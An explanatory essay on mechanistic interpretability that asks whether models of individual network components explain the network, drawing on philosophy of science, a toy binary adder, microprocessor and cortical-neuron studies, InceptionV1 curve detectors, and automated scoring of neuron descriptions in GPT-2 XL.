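# Do models of a neural network's individual components explain the network?

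## What a component model is, and how it can fall short of an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from examples rather than written by hand. The engineers who train a network can therefore read every number in it and still have little idea how it works. A common approach is to study one part of the network at a time. Researchers record what goes into the part and what comes out, then build something simpler that behaves the same way, which may be a sentence, an equation, or a smaller network. People disagree about how much these simpler models explain about the whole network. The disagreement matters in practice because some safety researchers hope to check what a network is doing by looking inside it, without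 having to trust its behaviour in tests.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words). For each token's position, it keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*. In each layer, components take the current vector as input and add their outputs to it, so the stream is a running total. After the last layer, the network converts the total at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

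*Attention heads* move information between positions. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then adds a correspondingly weighted mix of information from those positions to the current stream. An *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. In its simplest form, with x for the incoming vector, it computes

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b)

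where W_in and W_out are tables of weights, b is a list of constants and σ is a simple nonlinear function. One common choice of σ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each row of W_in belongs to one *neuron*. The neuron's activation is the number that σ yields for that row, and the matching column of W_out fixes what the neuron adds to the stream when it is active. One layer of a large model has many thousands of neurons.

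A *feature* is a direction or unit in the activations that stands for something recognisable, such as a vertical edge in a picture or positive sentiment in a text. Researchers also use the word for the edge or sentiment itself, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) attributes to confusing a symbol with what it represents. Early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons might serve as features, but many neurons looked *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to several seemingly unrelated things. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, this happens because networks store more features than they have neurons. Each feature gets its own direction spread over many neurons, and the directions are nearly perpendicular, so they interfere only a little. Researchers dispute how far superposition describes real networks.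 A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation.

A *component* is any part of a network that researchers study on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. A *component model* is a description, formula or small network that reproduces the input-output behaviour of one component. A written description of a neuron might be "active on the names of Canadian cities", which a person or a language model can use to predict where in a text the neuron will be active. A formula, when researchers can find one, gives the output directly. A trained substitute is a second network fitted to the component's recorded inputs and outputs. The best-known kind is the transcoder, a wide and sparsely active layer that imitates an MLP layer. Substitutes are available for almost any component, but they have the drawback of being neural networks themselves.

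### Redescribing and explaining

Philosophers of science were debating the difference between reproducing a behaviour and explaining it well before this field was. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if elements of the model plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The variables must correspond to parts or activities of the real system, and the mathematical dependencies among them to causal relations among those parts. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 equations for the nerve impulse lacked such a mapping, but they still yielded the impulse in the squid's giant axon and many electrical properties of other neurons. Hodgkin and Huxley themselves insisted that they had not explained the impulse. Biologists explained it gradually,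 as they worked out what the membrane was doing.

A *mechanistic explanation* describes the parts of a system, what each does and how their interactions produce the system's behaviour. A model that captures only the regularity in that behaviour is *descriptive*. Williams and colleagues apply this distinction to neural networks and say it matters in practice because someone who knows which parts produce a behaviour, and how, also knows something about how to change it.

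Not everyone accepts the mapping condition. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) analyses a model that neuroscientists use as an explanation even though it does not fit the mechanist framework. Ross counts it among "minimal models", which explain a behaviour by showing that most of the physical detail makes no difference to it. This is a fair point, since every usable explanation leaves things out, but a minimal model needs some argument that the missing detail is irrelevant, and a good match on ordinary inputs does not provide one. The mapping condition also leaves open which parts to map onto, and Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. In biology, a neuron's firing can be treated as a single step in one mechanism or, at a lower level, as a whole mechanism of ion channels, and which level matters depends on what the researcher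 wants to do.

The neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction in 1982. The *computational* level describes what problem a system solves and why, the *algorithmic* level describes what representations it uses and what steps it takes, and the *implementation* level describes how some physical material carries out those steps. For a neural network, the implementation level consists of multiplications by weights and the hardware that performs them. Researchers already know essentially everything at this level, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but they don't know the algorithm.

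Someone who knows a network's full implementation can give an explanation that is perfectly accurate but almost useless. For a network f and an input x with f(x) = y, they can write down every multiplication and addition in order. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y. The trace is complete, and every line corresponds to something the network really does, so it satisfies even the mapping condition. For a model with a billion weights, though, the trace contains roughly two billion operations per token and covers only one input. Changing one word of the input requires a new trace, and the old one doesn't show which steps mattered. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that an explanation has to compress by exploiting regularities, so that a short account covers many cases. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no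 easier to understand.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness to a network. *Behavioural faithfulness* requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. *Explanatory faithfulness* also requires their intermediate values to match at each stage. *Mechanistic faithfulness*, a term common in work on trained substitutes, is close to explanatory faithfulness and means reaching the same outputs by the same computation.

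### Two ways to add

A toy case makes the difference concrete. Suppose two circuits add pairs of numbers from 0 to 3. In binary each number takes two digits, a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, and the sum takes up to three. The carrying circuit works the way children learn to add on paper. It adds the right-hand digits, sends a carry c to the next column if both are 1, and adds up that column:

c = a₀ AND b₀

sum = (a₀ XOR b₀) + 2 · (a₁ + b₁ + c)

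where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two digits is 1. The table circuit does no arithmetic at all. It stores sixteen answers, one for each possible pair, and uses the four input digits as the address of the right entry.

The circuits give the same outputs on all sixteen inputs, so they are the same at Marr's computational level, and no test of their intact outputs can distinguish them. We can instead damage a part of each, by holding the carry wire at 0 in one and blanking the entry for 3 + 3 in the other so that it returns 0.

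| Sum | Either circuit, intact | Carrying circuit, carry held at 0 | Table circuit, one entry blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 + 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 + 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 + 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

With the wire broken, the carrying circuit fails whenever both numbers are odd, and its answer is always off by 2. The table circuit gets one sum wrong and the other fifteen right. Somebody who had modelled the carrying circuit as a lookup table would have predicted every answer correctly until the wire broke, but could not then have explained why four answers went wrong together. The circuits also differ in how they extend to larger numbers. To add three-digit binary numbers, the carrying circuit needs one more copy of a stage it already has, while the table grows from 16 entries to 64.

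### A microprocessor and a cortical neuron

With the adder, we know the answer in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017) had the same advantage with a real device in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would recover what any student of computer architecture knows about the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already reconstructed the wiring of the chip's 3,510 transistors from microscope images, accurately enough for a simulation to run old video games. Jonas and Kording therefore started with a complete wiring diagram and a perfect component model of every transistor, the equivalent of which brain researchers don't have. As "behaviours" they used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

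They disabled single transistors and checked whether each game would still boot. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped exactly one game, because they implement small generic functions, such as pieces of an adder, that this game happened to need and the others did not. Someone following the usual logic of lesion studies would wrongly conclude that the transistors that stopped only Donkey Kong were specific to that game.

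Jonas and Kording then treated each switch from off to on as a nerve spike, and plotted how often a transistor switched against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. Neuroscientists call such a plot a tuning curve and often use it to infer what a neuron is for. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. But Jonas and Kording knew from the design that none of the five they display relates directly to the pixel's brightness, and they suspect the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game.

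A satisfying account of the chip would describe how it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends the contents of its registers (small stores for single numbers) to a unit that adds or subtracts them. It would barely mention individual transistors. The methods did find real structure, and one statistical analysis picked out the chip's clock and its read-write signal, but none of them revealed that hierarchy. The experiments were blunt. Jonas and Kording themselves say that lesions could have been more informative had the chip been repeating a single operation, so the lesion result is stronger evidence against choosing behaviours poorly than against intervening. The problem for component models is harder to dismiss, because every one of them was perfect and together they still did not provide an understanding of the processor.

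Jonas and Kording also mention a different standard, under which we understand a brain region when we can describe its inputs, transformation and outputs accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic part. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, came close to this for one cell, though the cell was a detailed computer simulation rather than a living one. It simulated a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the rat's cortex, using thousands of equations for the currents along its dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs. They trained networks of many shapes to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether the simulated neuron would fire. A single hidden unit was enough for a textbook neuron that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold, but the realistic neuron required seven layers of 128 channels each. That network accounted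 for 94.6% of the variance in the voltage at the cell body. Its spike predictions had an area under the ROC curve of 0.991, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The version published in the journal *Neuron*, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that five to eight layers are needed and adds that the network did well on inputs far outside its training range.

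The network works well as a substitute for the simulation and runs several orders of magnitude faster. It is harder to judge as an explanation, because nothing in the training ties its seven layers to parts of the cell. Beniaguev and colleagues also caution that a much smaller network might exist that their search did not find. A reader can partly interpret the first layer's weights. One unit picks up inputs near the cell body and ignores the distant tuft of dendrites, and another does roughly the reverse. It is much less clear what the later layers do with these signals. ELSC's *Paper of the month* (2021), a lay summary from the Jerusalem brain research centre where the work was done, credits the network with making the neuron's function substantially more transparent. That is plausible in comparison with the simulation's thousands of differential equations, but the network is still less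 transparent than a model a person could hold in mind.

Beniaguev and colleagues got their most explanatory result by changing the neuron they were modelling. When they removed the currents through its NMDA receptors, which depend on voltage and so let neighbouring inputs affect one another, a network with one hidden layer fitted the neuron just as well. This traces most of the extra depth to the NMDA currents, which the seven-layer fit alone could not have done.

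Smaller models of neurons give something up to stay readable. Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel's model of 2003, which the review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes, has only two layers, and both have a counterpart in the cell: the hidden units stand for dendrites and the output unit for the threshold at the cell body. Kaplan and Craver's condition is easy to check there. Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, gave up generality instead. They simulated layer 5 neurons too, but only for the moment when an experimenter deflects a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat. For that condition a short formula does the work:

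P(spike) = g( Σ w_space(distance) · w_time(delay) − penalty(time since last spike) )

The sum runs over the active synapses, with positive weights for excitatory inputs and negative ones for inhibitory inputs, and g turns the total into a probability. The formula gives most weight to synapses near the cell body that were active a few milliseconds ago, and subtracts something if the cell has just fired. It predicted whether the neuron would fire within 25 milliseconds of the deflection with 96.7% accuracy for the best of seven simulated neurons, and 90.9% on average.

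Bast and colleagues used the short formula to ask further questions by running the count separately for each population of input cells. For the whisker that a neuron mainly serves, the thalamus provides the initial drive; for neighbouring whiskers, most of the drive comes from a group of cells at the border of layers 5 and 6. Silencing that group in the formula narrowed the range of whiskers the neuron responded to, as it had in an earlier experiment on live animals. The formula has no term for calcium spikes in the dendrites. These occurred in 18% of the trials they checked, but the formula was about as accurate in those trials as in the others. A minimal model needs this kind of evidence, though here it covers only one condition. The formula cannot produce the bursts of spikes that are more common in awake animals, and Bast and colleagues expect each new condition to require its own reduction.

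### Three tests

A component model passes the *fit test* if it predicts the component's output on ordinary inputs. Researchers usually report a correlation, an accuracy or a share of variance explained. The test takes little effort and is worth running first, because a model that fails it is not a model of the component. But even a lookup table passes it perfectly as a model of the carrying circuit. A score also means little unless the reader knows which inputs counted as ordinary.

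A component model passes the *intervention test* if it still agrees with the component when inputs are unusual or when someone changes values inside the network. The two usual interventions are ablation and activation patching. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. The average is often safer, because zero may be a value that the rest of the network never receives in normal running. If performance on a task then drops, the component mattered to that task. Ablation does not show what the component was contributing, so a transistor whose removal stops Donkey Kong from running can be mistaken for one that is specific to that game.

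*Activation patching* is more specific. The researcher runs the network on two prompts that differ in one respect, say "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", copies one internal activation from the Colosseum run into the same place in the Eiffel Tower run, and measures how far the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If D is the network's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris", a common measure is

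effect = (D_patched − D_Eiffel) / (D_Colosseum − D_Eiffel)

which is 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when it carries the whole difference. The adder shows why this tells more than ablation. Copy the carry wire's value from the sum 1 + 1 into the sum 0 + 0, and the carrying circuit returns 2. Copy it into 2 + 1 and the circuit returns 5. The patch adds 2 both times, just as anyone who had identified the wire as a carry would predict. The table circuit has no carry to copy.

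Ayonrinde and Jaburi require both interventions before saying that an activation represents a property, a criterion they take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activation must correlate with the property, removing the information must hurt the network's performance, and patching it in from elsewhere must make the network process an input that lacks the property as if it had it. Neuroscientists who work with simulated cells have paired methods in a similar way. *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins* (Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets users reduce a neuron model to a few parameters, manipulate its parts, or apply either procedure to the results of the other.

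Component models pass the *composition test* if together they reproduce the whole network's behaviour and show why it arises. To check reproduction, researchers can replace some of the original network's components with trained approximations, which gives a *replacement model*, and compare its outputs with the original's. The outputs can differ even when each approximation fits well on its own, because a small error in one layer gives the next layer an unusual input. Component models can also reproduce behaviour without explaining it. The simulated microprocessor reproduces Donkey Kong from the level of transistors up, but this doesn't help an observer understand its registers or instructions. A brain rebuilt from seven-layer substitutes, one for each neuron, would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

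How strictly to apply the tests depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a rough account is often enough to monitor or steer a network, whereas guarantees about a safety-critical system may require a far more precise one.

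## Curve detectors rebuilt by hand in an image network

The seven-layer substitute for a cortical neuron fitted its target closely, but no one had matched its layers to parts of the cell. In work published in 2020 and 2021, a group at OpenAI got further with ten neurons in an image classifier. They worked out what the neurons respond to, read from the weights how earlier neurons produce that response, and then wrote replacements by hand. Neel Nanda, in *An extremely opinionated annotated list of my favourite mechanistic interpretability papers*, calls the result a gold standard for interpretability.

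The classifier was InceptionV1, which Google researchers introduced in 2014 to sort photographs into categories. It is a *convolutional* network, meaning each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the previous layer, and the network applies the same neuron at every position in the image. The ten neurons are in layer 3b, the fifth from the input.

*Zoom In*, the essay that introduced the group's series, proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that researchers can study features rigorously. Many researchers doubted that neurons had meanings that could be put into words. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose curves as a test case for practical reasons. Nearly everyone already accepted that the first layer of image networks contains edge detectors, and a curve is a modest step beyond an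 edge. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and layer 3b is close enough to the pixels for a person to trace every connection back.

They separated four claims that people tend to treat as one when they call neurons curve detectors: the neurons respond to curves themselves rather than to something that usually accompanies curves; they do so across many sizes, colours and textures; they have no meaningful second function; and the ten together cover every orientation.

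### From photographs to drawn curves

The first evidence came from *feature visualisation*, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image to make one neuron as active as possible. For these neurons the result was always a curve, even when the program was also set to produce varied images. A neuron that responded about equally to two unrelated things should have produced images of both. But the method only shows what activates a neuron most strongly, so it could miss a weaker response to something quite different.

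Cammarata and colleagues then studied how one neuron, 3b:379, responded to ordinary photographs. It was active for 11% of them. The images that activated it most contained curves like the one in its visualisation, while curves that were too flat or slightly turned activated it less. Straight lines left it near its threshold, and curves turned more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation pushed it furthest below. Many of the top images were of clocks, so the neuron might have been detecting clocks. To check, the researchers multiplied each earlier neuron's activation by its weight into 3b:379 and visualised the result, which showed that the curved parts of the pictures were responsible for the activation.

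Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. The labels separated well by activation, but strong activations are very rare, and most of the images labelled as curves fell where the neuron was weakly active or silent. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation level *a* by how much it adds to the neuron's average output:

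contribution(a) = a · p(a)

where p(a) is how often that level occurs. By this measure curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. They put the rest down to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that set the neuron off. Some of it surely is, since the weighted visualisations revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, after so many hours of looking at curves that he was seeing afterimages. Still, 45% is a lot to assign to error on the strength of one person's labels, and this is the weakest part of the case.

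The next experiments measured *tuning curves*, the plots of response against one property of the stimulus that had proved misleading on the microprocessor. There, pixel brightness varied along with everything else in the game, whereas here the experimenters turned the stimulus themselves. As they rotated images, each neuron's response rose and fell in a single bump around its own best angle, and as one neuron went quiet another became active. Roughly,

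activation of neuron i ≈ g(θ − θᵢ)

where θ is the orientation of the curve, θᵢ is the angle that suits neuron i best, and g is a bump of about the same shape for all ten.

The group also drew curves from scratch, varying their angle and radius, because photographs are not labelled with either. These simple drawings raised the neurons' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their dataset average. The region of strong response forms a triangle when plotted against angle and radius, narrow for gentle curves and wide for tight ones. A tight curve turns through more directions over the same length, and a full circle contains all of them, so part of it is more likely to match the orientation a given neuron detects. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

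The neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and a little to straight edges, so they might respond to anything with the right orientation. Cammarata and colleagues tested this with angles, two straight lines meeting at a corner. The neurons responded weakly when either line matched the direction of the preferred curve and more strongly when both roughly did. Rounding the corner in steps strengthened the response each time.

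The drawings also revealed two problems. Barely visible changes to a curve sometimes shifted a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, a fragility that no one would expect from the description "responds to curves at this angle". The ten neurons also left two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. Other neurons, each responding to curves at two different angles, partly filled these gaps.

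### Reading the weights

All of this describes what the neurons respond to. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, turned to how the network computes the response. Before the nonlinearity, the value of a 3b neuron at position p is a weighted sum over the previous layer, 3a:

value(p) = b + Σⱼ Σ_d wⱼ(d) · aⱼ(p + d)

Here j runs over the neurons of 3a, d runs over small offsets in the image, aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, and b is a constant. For each j, the numbers wⱼ(d) form a small grid. A reader can interpret this grid only after learning what neuron j responds to. If it responds to lines rising to the right, for example, the grid shows where around p such a line is evidence for a curve and where it is evidence against one.

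On this reading, the layers build curves in stages. Edge detectors feed rough line detectors, which feed detectors for cleaner lines and early curves, and these feed the curve neurons of 3b. At each stage, the positive weights follow the tangent of the shape being built. An arch detector, for example, has positive weights for rising lines on the left, level lines at the top and falling lines on the right.

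The same pattern then recurs in rotated form. Take the grid that connects a line at angle ψ to a curve at angle θ. Turn the line and the curve by the same amount φ, and the grid between the turned pair is approximately the old one turned by φ:

w(θ + φ, ψ + φ) ≈ rotate_φ[ w(θ, ψ) ]

Researchers call this *equivariance*. Someone who understands one curve neuron therefore largely understands the other nine. The lines and early curves come in rotated sets too, so together these symmetries cut the amount to be understood by a factor of about 50.

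The weights distinguish between ways of detecting curves that can produce similar tuning curves. Ten neurons that each stored a large collection of curve templates could have much the same tuning as ten that assemble curves from lines, just as the table circuit gives the same sums as the carrying circuit. The weights also explain the odd responses to edges and angles. A neuron that adds up evidence from tangent lines will get some evidence from one straight line and more from two, so those responses follow from the method and don't indicate a second function. A sample of photographs can always miss a rare trigger, but the list of incoming weights is finite and would include any strong connection from an unrelated neuron.

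However, the reading is only as accurate as the labels on the earlier neurons. If a supposed line detector in 3a also responds to something nobody noticed, the account of every curve neuron it feeds will contain the same mistake.

### The hand-set network

Finally, the group wrote a curve-detecting network themselves. Chris Olah made the first version, a short program that set the weights of an empty network according to the account above, without copying them from InceptionV1. The network had hundreds of neurons across five layers and about 50,000 weights. Its neurons responded to drawn curves of many radii and orientations in roughly the same way as InceptionV1's. The group then put the artificial neurons into InceptionV1's circuit and compared performance.

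The philosopher Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, uses the project to show that neural networks allow mechanistic explanations of the kind biologists give. Once scientists know the parts and their roles, they sometimes *recompose* what they have learned into a working model. Recomposition is optional in that scheme, but it matters a lot here because the hand-set weights came from a written account of how curves are built. Had the account left out an essential step, the network would probably not have detected curves. Agreement between a trained substitute and its target is little evidence that anybody understands the target, because the substitute was fitted to the target's outputs.

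The hand-built detectors show that the account is sufficient to produce curve detectors. They don't show that InceptionV1 works the same way, because curve detectors can be built on several different principles, and most of them would respond similarly to drawn arcs. The evidence that the network uses this method still comes from its weights. But reading the weights isn't enough on its own, because an account based on a few large weights could sound plausible even if much of the computation depended on thousands of small ones that nobody examined.

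Swapping the neurons inside the classifier is a harder trial than comparing plots, because the later layers need whatever the natural neurons supplied, including anything the experimenters didn't think to measure. One way to score such a swap is by the share of lost accuracy that returns:

share recovered = (A_hand-set − A_removed) / (A_original − A_removed)

where each A is the classifier's accuracy with that version of the neurons. It is tempting to read the result as the percentage of the neurons that researchers understand, but it isn't that. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method for checking whether an interpretation is faithful to a network, warns that a similar percentage, based on loss, can be negative or exceed 100% and means little as a fraction. Part of the trouble is the baseline, since ablating neurons, even to their average, can make performance drop by more or less than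 their real contribution.

The swap is imperfect, partly because the artificial neurons handle clean drawings but lack the natural ones' tolerance of changes in colour and texture. In InceptionV1, shape neurons in later layers take in increasingly sophisticated information about texture and surface, and the hand-set version leaves most of this out. The fragility to tiny changes remains unexplained. The natural neurons also become more active when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the spokes of a wheel. This effect, which the group named *combing*, is unexplained too. *Curve Detectors* lists several possible causes, including the spokes and clock markings of the modern world and a side effect of a shortcut in the wiring, but does not clearly favour any of them.

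### How far the explanation reaches

The description "a curve at this angle" does well on the fit test when activations are strong and less well when they are weak. It does better than most component models on the intervention test because it predicts responses to drawings quite unlike the training photographs, though it doesn't predict the sudden jumps in response between nearly identical drawings. The hand-set network adds a working account of the steps from pixels to layer 3b, which the description doesn't provide.

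The curve detector work doesn't explain how the network's components combine. The first five layers of InceptionV1 contain 1,056 neurons, and the ten curve detectors are only a small part of what the later layers use. *Causal scrubbing* fairly describes the behaviour this work explains as a correlation between a neuron's activation and the angle of a drawn curve. Much more would be needed to explain why the network labels a photograph as a clock. The swap shows that later layers can use the artificial neurons, but not what they use them for.

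The time required matters too. Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week for the ten neurons but spent months. They answered that the basics of a neuron family are usually visible at a glance, and that they spent the months on detail. That answer is reasonable if a rough account is enough, but a rough account of a curve neuron leaves out its fragility, which they needed drawn curves to find.

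Curves were also a relatively easy case. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a companion article about neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other, calls curve detectors unsurprising, because biologists already knew of them in animals' visual cortex and it is easy to imagine building them from edges. The group therefore began with a good hypothesis. Orientation is a single number that experimenters can vary freely, and because the task is symmetric, one explanation covers a whole family of neurons. A neuron that responds to legal language or sarcasm has no obvious equivalent of rotation. Even within InceptionV1, neurons soon become harder to explain. In the next layer, a neuron that looks like a curve detector with a confusing response at two other angles turns out to respond to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The same network also has a well-known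 neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

Later work has questioned whether the ten neurons were the right parts to study. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions at a time, and found more curve detectors in the gaps between the known ones. These were directions spread over several neurons, so a search through single neurons would have missed them. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, argued that all the curve neurons read from one continuous *manifold*, a smooth low-dimensional shape in the space of activations, with each neuron covering a slice of orientations. The tuning curves already suggest this, because if every neuron has the same bump at a different angle, turning a curve through a full circle moves the ten activations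 smoothly around a closed loop.

To find such shapes, Fel and colleagues replaced the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with small groups of directions that switch on together. They tested the method on artificial data generated as sums of manifolds, the structure it assumes. The groups recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance in each underlying factor, against about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder. The comparison therefore shows how much single directions miss if real networks also represent things as sums of manifolds. If they do, the explanation of how lines make curves can still be correct, but the natural component is the whole range of orientations, and the ten neurons are samples from it.

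## Predicting a neuron's activity from a written description

Explaining ten curve detectors took months, and GPT-2 XL, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons. Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the curve detectors, had the idea of using another language model to explain neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, then used GPT-4 again to grade the descriptions. Their grading procedure, *simulation scoring*, is an automated fit test. Most later work on describing neurons either uses it or replaces it with a method that takes less computation.

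### Describe, simulate, compare

The procedure starts by running GPT-2 XL on a large sample of text and recording the neuron's activation at every token. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, list the settings. Negative activations become zero, and the rest become whole numbers from 0 to 10. One copy of GPT-4, the *explainer*, reads five of the excerpts that activated the neuron most, each 64 tokens long and annotated with these numbers, and writes a phrase to cover them. A second copy, the *simulator*, gets the phrase but not the activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token of some new excerpts. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s, with the tokens of all the new excerpts pooled:

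score = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)² ]

where ā and s̄ are averages. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one unrelated to the neuron scores about 0.

Suppose the description is "names of Canadian cities" and the new text is six words long, with one token per word.

| Token | She | moved | from | Toronto | to | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
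| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Both rows average 2. Toronto adds (8 − 2)(6 − 2) = 24 to the top of the fraction, Ottawa adds 8, and the other four words add 4 each, for a total of 48. The bottom is √(56 · 48), or about 51.8, so the score is 0.93. The score is high even though the simulator was off by 2 on both cities, because correlation depends mostly on having the peaks in the right places. Correlation ignores scale, so predicting 3 for each city would have scored the same. If the neuron were active on Toronto and silent on Ottawa, the same simulation would still score 0.63, although one of the two activations it predicts would not occur.

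Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random excerpts may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore usually scored a description on five additional top-activating excerpts mixed with five random ones. They also computed scores on random excerpts by themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which applied the procedure to learned directions rather than neurons, found that scores on random excerpts alone were significantly lower.

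Bills and colleagues had a stricter measure too, which they treated as the gold standard. *Ablation scoring* puts the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL in place of the real ones and measures how much the model's predictions for the next token change:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average)

A description scores 1 if the substitution makes no difference and 0 if it is no better than the constant. Scoring every neuron this way would have taken a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation, which they found tracked this score reasonably well.

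### The scores for GPT-2 XL

In its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI reports more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, but says that the vast majority of the descriptions score poorly. Most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their seminar notes *Automated Interpretability*, give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons of layer 10. Scores fell in later layers, and fell sharply for neurons in larger models.

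These numbers are from 2023, when people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, but there was a limit to how much better descriptions could have raised them. Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions spread over many neurons. They alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the description, and the average score rose to 0.718. Some increase was certain because the search optimised the score itself, but one this large suggests that many neurons scored badly because no short phrase fits them.

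### Scoring without a description

Pooling tokens from different excerpts can give a positive score to predictions that are the same for every token within an excerpt. Suppose we add a second excerpt to the six-token example, with six tokens on which the neuron is inactive, and replace the simulator with a rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first excerpt and 0 for every token in the second. The rule scores 0.42, even though it uses no description and makes the same prediction for "Toronto" and "from".

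Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found the same effect in OpenAI's published data, which lists each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout those five excerpts and nowhere else scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. Chen devised the rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4's simulator never saw the order of the excerpts, so it was not using this rule. Still, a score of about 0.2 is poor evidence that a description picks out the right tokens. The descriptions did carry information, since with a newer simulator called Jev, the same neurons scored 0.197 with their own descriptions and 0.017 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score a rule can get without using the description.

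Chance also affects which components score highest, more than the average scores indicate. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the features of sparse autoencoders rather than neurons, and repeated the procedure with different random draws of activating examples from the same collection of text. Average simulation scores stayed fairly stable, but the ten best features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. It therefore makes sense to rescore a high-scoring feature on fresh text before studying it closely.

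### All and only the right inputs

If a neuron's description is "days of the week", the neuron should be active on every day of the week and on nothing else. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested both predictions on 300 neurons, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For the first prediction, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. For the second, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the words it was active on fit the description.

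The neurons were active on 64% of the words that the descriptions covered (*precision*), and the descriptions covered 50% of the words on which the neurons were active (*recall*). The neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday in one test sentence but not to Thursday in another, and a neuron labelled as responding to four-digit years was active on 1959 but not on 2003. The combined measure, F1, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons, so the descriptions did help predict activity. But the neurons tested were only the best half a per cent or so, with simulation scores between 0.8 and 1. Within that group, a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), although a correlation would be hard to detect in such a narrow range of scores.

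Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a made-up neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the description predicts is false. The five top-activating excerpts all contain "2000", which the description predicts correctly, so only a random excerpt containing "2001" can expose the error. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", a sample of five random excerpts will include one about 0.5% of the time. Otherwise the false description gets a perfect score. OpenAI's team found a real example, a neuron for phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". Zhang and Wang recount that the description "stop" scores highly for this neuron because every top excerpt contains the word. The scoring method therefore favours descriptions that are too broad.

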